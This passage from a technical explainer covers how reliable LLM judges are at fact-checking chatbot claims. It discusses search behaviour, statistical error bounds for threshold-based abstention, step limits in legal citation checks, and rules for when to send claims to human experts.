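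Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of its searches. When it gave a verdict on a claim, it was still correct 97.5% of the time. The researchers then gave seven model set-ups the same ten search results for each fact. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it had opened a page and cited it. Weaker models may explain some of this gap, because the smallest model also opened the fewest pages.

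A more direct test used claims that named an athlete's former club. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of 50 false claims, all without opening a page. When the page was already in its prompt, it accepted none. Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 of 49 false claims accepted to 8 of 49. In a related experiment, when Qwen3 8B gave the old club despite having the page, its internal predictions favoured the new club at first, then switched to the old one in the final layers. Putting the page in the prompt also removed the other search results, which may explain some of the improvement.

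The short extracts shown in search results are especially poor for medicine, where they contained the new wording for only 5 of the 62 drug-label changes. A judge's software should therefore fetch the most relevant pages and put them in the prompt, instead of relying on the judge to open them.

### Judge, search or abstain

A judge could also decide for itself when it needs to search and when it should give no verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues turn this into a rule with two thresholds, t1 and t2:

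1. The judge gives a verdict from memory, with an uncertainty score U1. If U1 is no higher than t1, the system accepts the verdict.
2. If U1 is higher than t1, the system searches the web using the original question, and the judge gives a new verdict with a score U2. If U2 is no higher than t2, the system accepts the new verdict.
3. If U2 is also too high, the system abstains and marks the case for a person.

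The uncertainty score is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge model assigns to the answer being correct. The score is highest, at 0.69, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.06 when p is 1% or 99%. A developer can calculate the score only if the model's provider reveals these probabilities.

To set the thresholds, the developer runs the judge on calibration examples, meaning cases with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, the developer counts the accepted verdicts, m, and the wrong ones among them, w. The observed error rate, w/m, could be low by luck, so the method uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound:

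**Upper bound = BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w)**

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative distribution function, and most statistics software can calculate it. The bound is the error rate at which a judge would have a δ chance of making w or fewer mistakes in m verdicts. With δ at 5%, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than the bound.

When the judge gets all m verdicts right, the bound on its error rate is simple to calculate. A judge with error rate R gets m verdicts right with probability (1 − R)^m, and setting this equal to δ gives the bound R = 1 − δ^(1/m). With 59 verdicts and δ at 5%, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%. The table shows how many accepted verdicts a developer needs at 95% confidence.

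| Wrong verdicts among those accepted | To certify an error rate below 5% | To certify an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A developer needs to label more claims than the number of accepted verdicts required, because the judge won't accept every verdict. If it accepts one in five, a developer needs about 295 labelled claims to get 59 accepted verdicts. Two experts who each label every claim, at six minutes per claim, would need a combined 59 hours.

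### What happened on trivia questions

Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four general-knowledge question sets. For each set, they used half of these questions to choose the thresholds that accepted the most verdicts while keeping the bound within a target, then measured the results on the other half. The table shows averages over 100 random splits for Qwen3 14B, the largest of their four judges, grading answers from Qwen3 8B.

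| Question set | Target 5%: accepted, wrong | Target 10%: accepted, wrong | Target 20%: accepted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21%, 4% | 78%, 9% | 100%, 14% |
| PopQA | 19%, 2% | 89%, 9% | 100%, 12% |
| HotpotQA | 2%, 2% | 26%, 8% | 86%, 18% |
| Natural Questions | 0%, none accepted | 5%, 5% | 81%, 18% |

The average error rate stayed within the target for all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. But with a 5% target, no combination accepted more than 21% of verdicts, and many accepted almost none. A 20% target accepts most verdicts, but up to one in five of them can be wrong, which is too many for drug doses.

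Allowing the judge to search greatly increased the number of verdicts the system could accept. With Qwen3 8B as the judge and a 20% target, the system accepted 5% of verdicts on HotpotQA from memory alone and 74% with search. It accepted 57% when the judge was given the search instructions but no search results, so most of the gain came without any retrieved evidence. With a 10% target, the system accepted more verdicts without the results than with them, 9% against 4%. Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence for the gain, but the search instructions may simply produce more useful uncertainty scores.

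A better uncertainty score can also help. Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. With a 5% target, it raised the share of verdicts accepted on PopQA from 0% to 71%, but lowered it on TriviaQA from 12% to 0%.

### Using the method for specialist claims

The guarantee applies only to cases like the calibration examples, so it doesn't cover questions about drug doses if the thresholds were set on trivia. A developer also has to recalibrate after changing the judge, the chatbot or the kind of question. Changes in search results may matter less. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but error rates stayed within the targets. Questions about medical guidelines would be a harder test because the right answers can change too.

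The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. Fifty-nine claims from one long answer are not, because a single misunderstanding can make the judge wrong about several of them. Taking one claim from each answer avoids this problem.

Choosing thresholds and calculating the bound on the same examples makes the result look better than it is. With 1,000 examples, there can be a million pairs of thresholds, and some will look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues offer a strict correction that divides δ by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, certifying an error rate below 5% would take 328 accepted verdicts without a mistake instead of 59. In their test with Qwen3 8B as the judge and a 20% error target, the correction cut the share of verdicts accepted on Natural Questions from 82% to 5%. With a 5% target, the system accepted no verdicts on any of the four sets.

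They consider this correction much too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts. A developer can avoid the correction by choosing the thresholds on one set of labelled claims and testing them on a fresh set. The ordinary bound then applies, as long as the developer doesn't keep adjusting the thresholds until they pass.

A low error rate can also be meaningless when errors are rare. In MedExpert, a judge that accepted every sentence would meet a 5% target and catch no errors. A developer should therefore apply the formula separately to wrong claims, where m is the number of wrong claims in the test and w is the number the judge accepts. If the judge accepts none of 59 wrong claims, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. GPT-5.4 accepted 38 of the 86 errors in MedExpert even under the broadest flagging rule, so its true miss rate could be as high as about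 54%.

Another weakness of the rule in expert fields is that a judge that is confidently wrong never searches. Qwen3 14B, judging from memory, accepted "Chad" as the North African country with a plain green flag, writing that Chad's flag "is indeed a single solid green rectangle". It rejected the answer after reading search results about Libya's former flag. If its initial uncertainty score had been low enough, it would not have searched. The same could happen with the 2016 aspirin advice or *Chevron*, which may appear many times in a model's training data. Calibration limits the overall rate of such mistakes, but not the rate for one kind of claim. A judge should therefore always search when a claim could do serious harm or may be out of date. It should also read full pages, whereas the system that Badshah and colleagues tested used only titles and extracts from three search results.

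The researchers didn't send any abstentions to people, so their results don't show how much expert time the method would take. A judge that abstains could still narrow the choice for the expert. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a system that first makes a shortlist likely to contain the right choice, then picks one only if it can certify the choice as reliable. The system chooses between competing answers, but a fact-checking judge might use the same idea to narrow the verdict to "refuted" or "no evidence" before an expert reviews the claim.

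### Running out of steps

A judge can also miss an error because it stops before checking the claim. GPT-5 missed 49 errors in the legal citation test. Liu and colleagues attribute 36.7% of these misses to the limit of 30 steps per excerpt, and another 30.6% to unreliable behaviour, such as finishing before checking every citation or answering in the wrong format.

Liu and colleagues say this analysis covers only invented citations, wrong case names and misquotations. But GPT-5 missed only about two errors of those kinds, and the percentages match 18 and 15 of its 49 misses, so they probably cover all five kinds of error.

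Raising the limit would help, but GPT-5 also wasted steps. In 26.4% of excerpts it repeated a search within a single decision. In 8.2% it searched again after finding the necessary information, which sometimes made it less confident in a correct result. Claude Code made about as many tool calls per excerpt as GPT-5 took steps, and only 7.4% of its calls were exact repeats.

The problem would be worse in a full brief. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or roughly four per citation, and the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations. At that rate, checking the whole brief would take more than 4,000 steps. Each citation should have its own step limit, so that one difficult case can't use up the steps meant for the others.

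When the judge reaches its limit before checking a citation, it should report the citation as unchecked. If GPT-5 had done this for all 18 errors it missed because of the limit, and a person had then caught them, the share of errors caught would have risen from 84% to 90%.

### Which claims to send to an expert

Huang and colleagues recommend sending a claim to an expert when the judge's confidence is low and the stakes are high. This rule would miss the most dangerous cases, in which the judge gives a wrong verdict with high confidence. A claim that could do serious harm needs stronger safeguards whatever the judge's confidence level.

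Many of the other cases can be decided by cost. Asking an expert to check a claim is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is wrong, multiplied by the cost of letting the error through, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and takes six minutes per claim, so each check costs $15. In the earlier example of 1,000 medical claims, about 14% of flagged claims and 2.3% of passed claims were wrong. A check is then worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $110 for a flagged claim or $650 for a passed one. Experts miss some errors too, which raises both figures.

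The choice of which labels to send for review also affects how much time experts spend. On the full MedExpert set, at six minutes per sentence, reviewing only sentences with a "refuted" claim would take nearly two hours for each marked error found. Adding every sentence with a "no evidence" or "conflicting evidence" claim would take over four hours for each additional error. That extra time is hard to justify for minor claims, but may be reasonable for drug doses.

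| Judge's result | Minor claim | Claim that could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by a full, current source | Accept | Ask an expert, unless the judge has a low enough miss rate on similar wrong claims |
| Supported only by an abstract or search extract | Accept, but note the limited source | Get the full text and judge again, or ask an expert |
| Refuted | Remove or correct the claim | Ask an expert |
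| No evidence | Mark as unverified | Ask an expert |
| Conflicting evidence | Check that the answer mentions the dispute | Ask an expert |
| Unchecked | Mark as unchecked | Ask an expert |

A developer can put this into practice as follows:

1. **Sort the claims by possible harm before judging them.** Doses, drug interactions, filing deadlines and the main rulings in a legal argument belong in the serious group.
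2. **Search for every serious claim.** Put the full pages in the judge's prompt, and give each claim its own allowance of steps.
3. **Use the table to decide what happens next.** If no expert is available for a serious claim, hold the answer back or remove the claim.
4. **Give the expert what they need to decide.** This includes the original sentence, the sources and the reason for the referral. For the most serious claims, the expert should decide before reading the judge's argument, as when labelling a test set.
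5. **Check a random sample of accepted verdicts.** If an expert finds no mistakes in 299, the error rate among accepted verdicts is below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes about 30 hours at six minutes each.
6. **Test again after any change to the judge, the chatbot or the kind of question.** Until the new results are in, send all serious claims to an expert.
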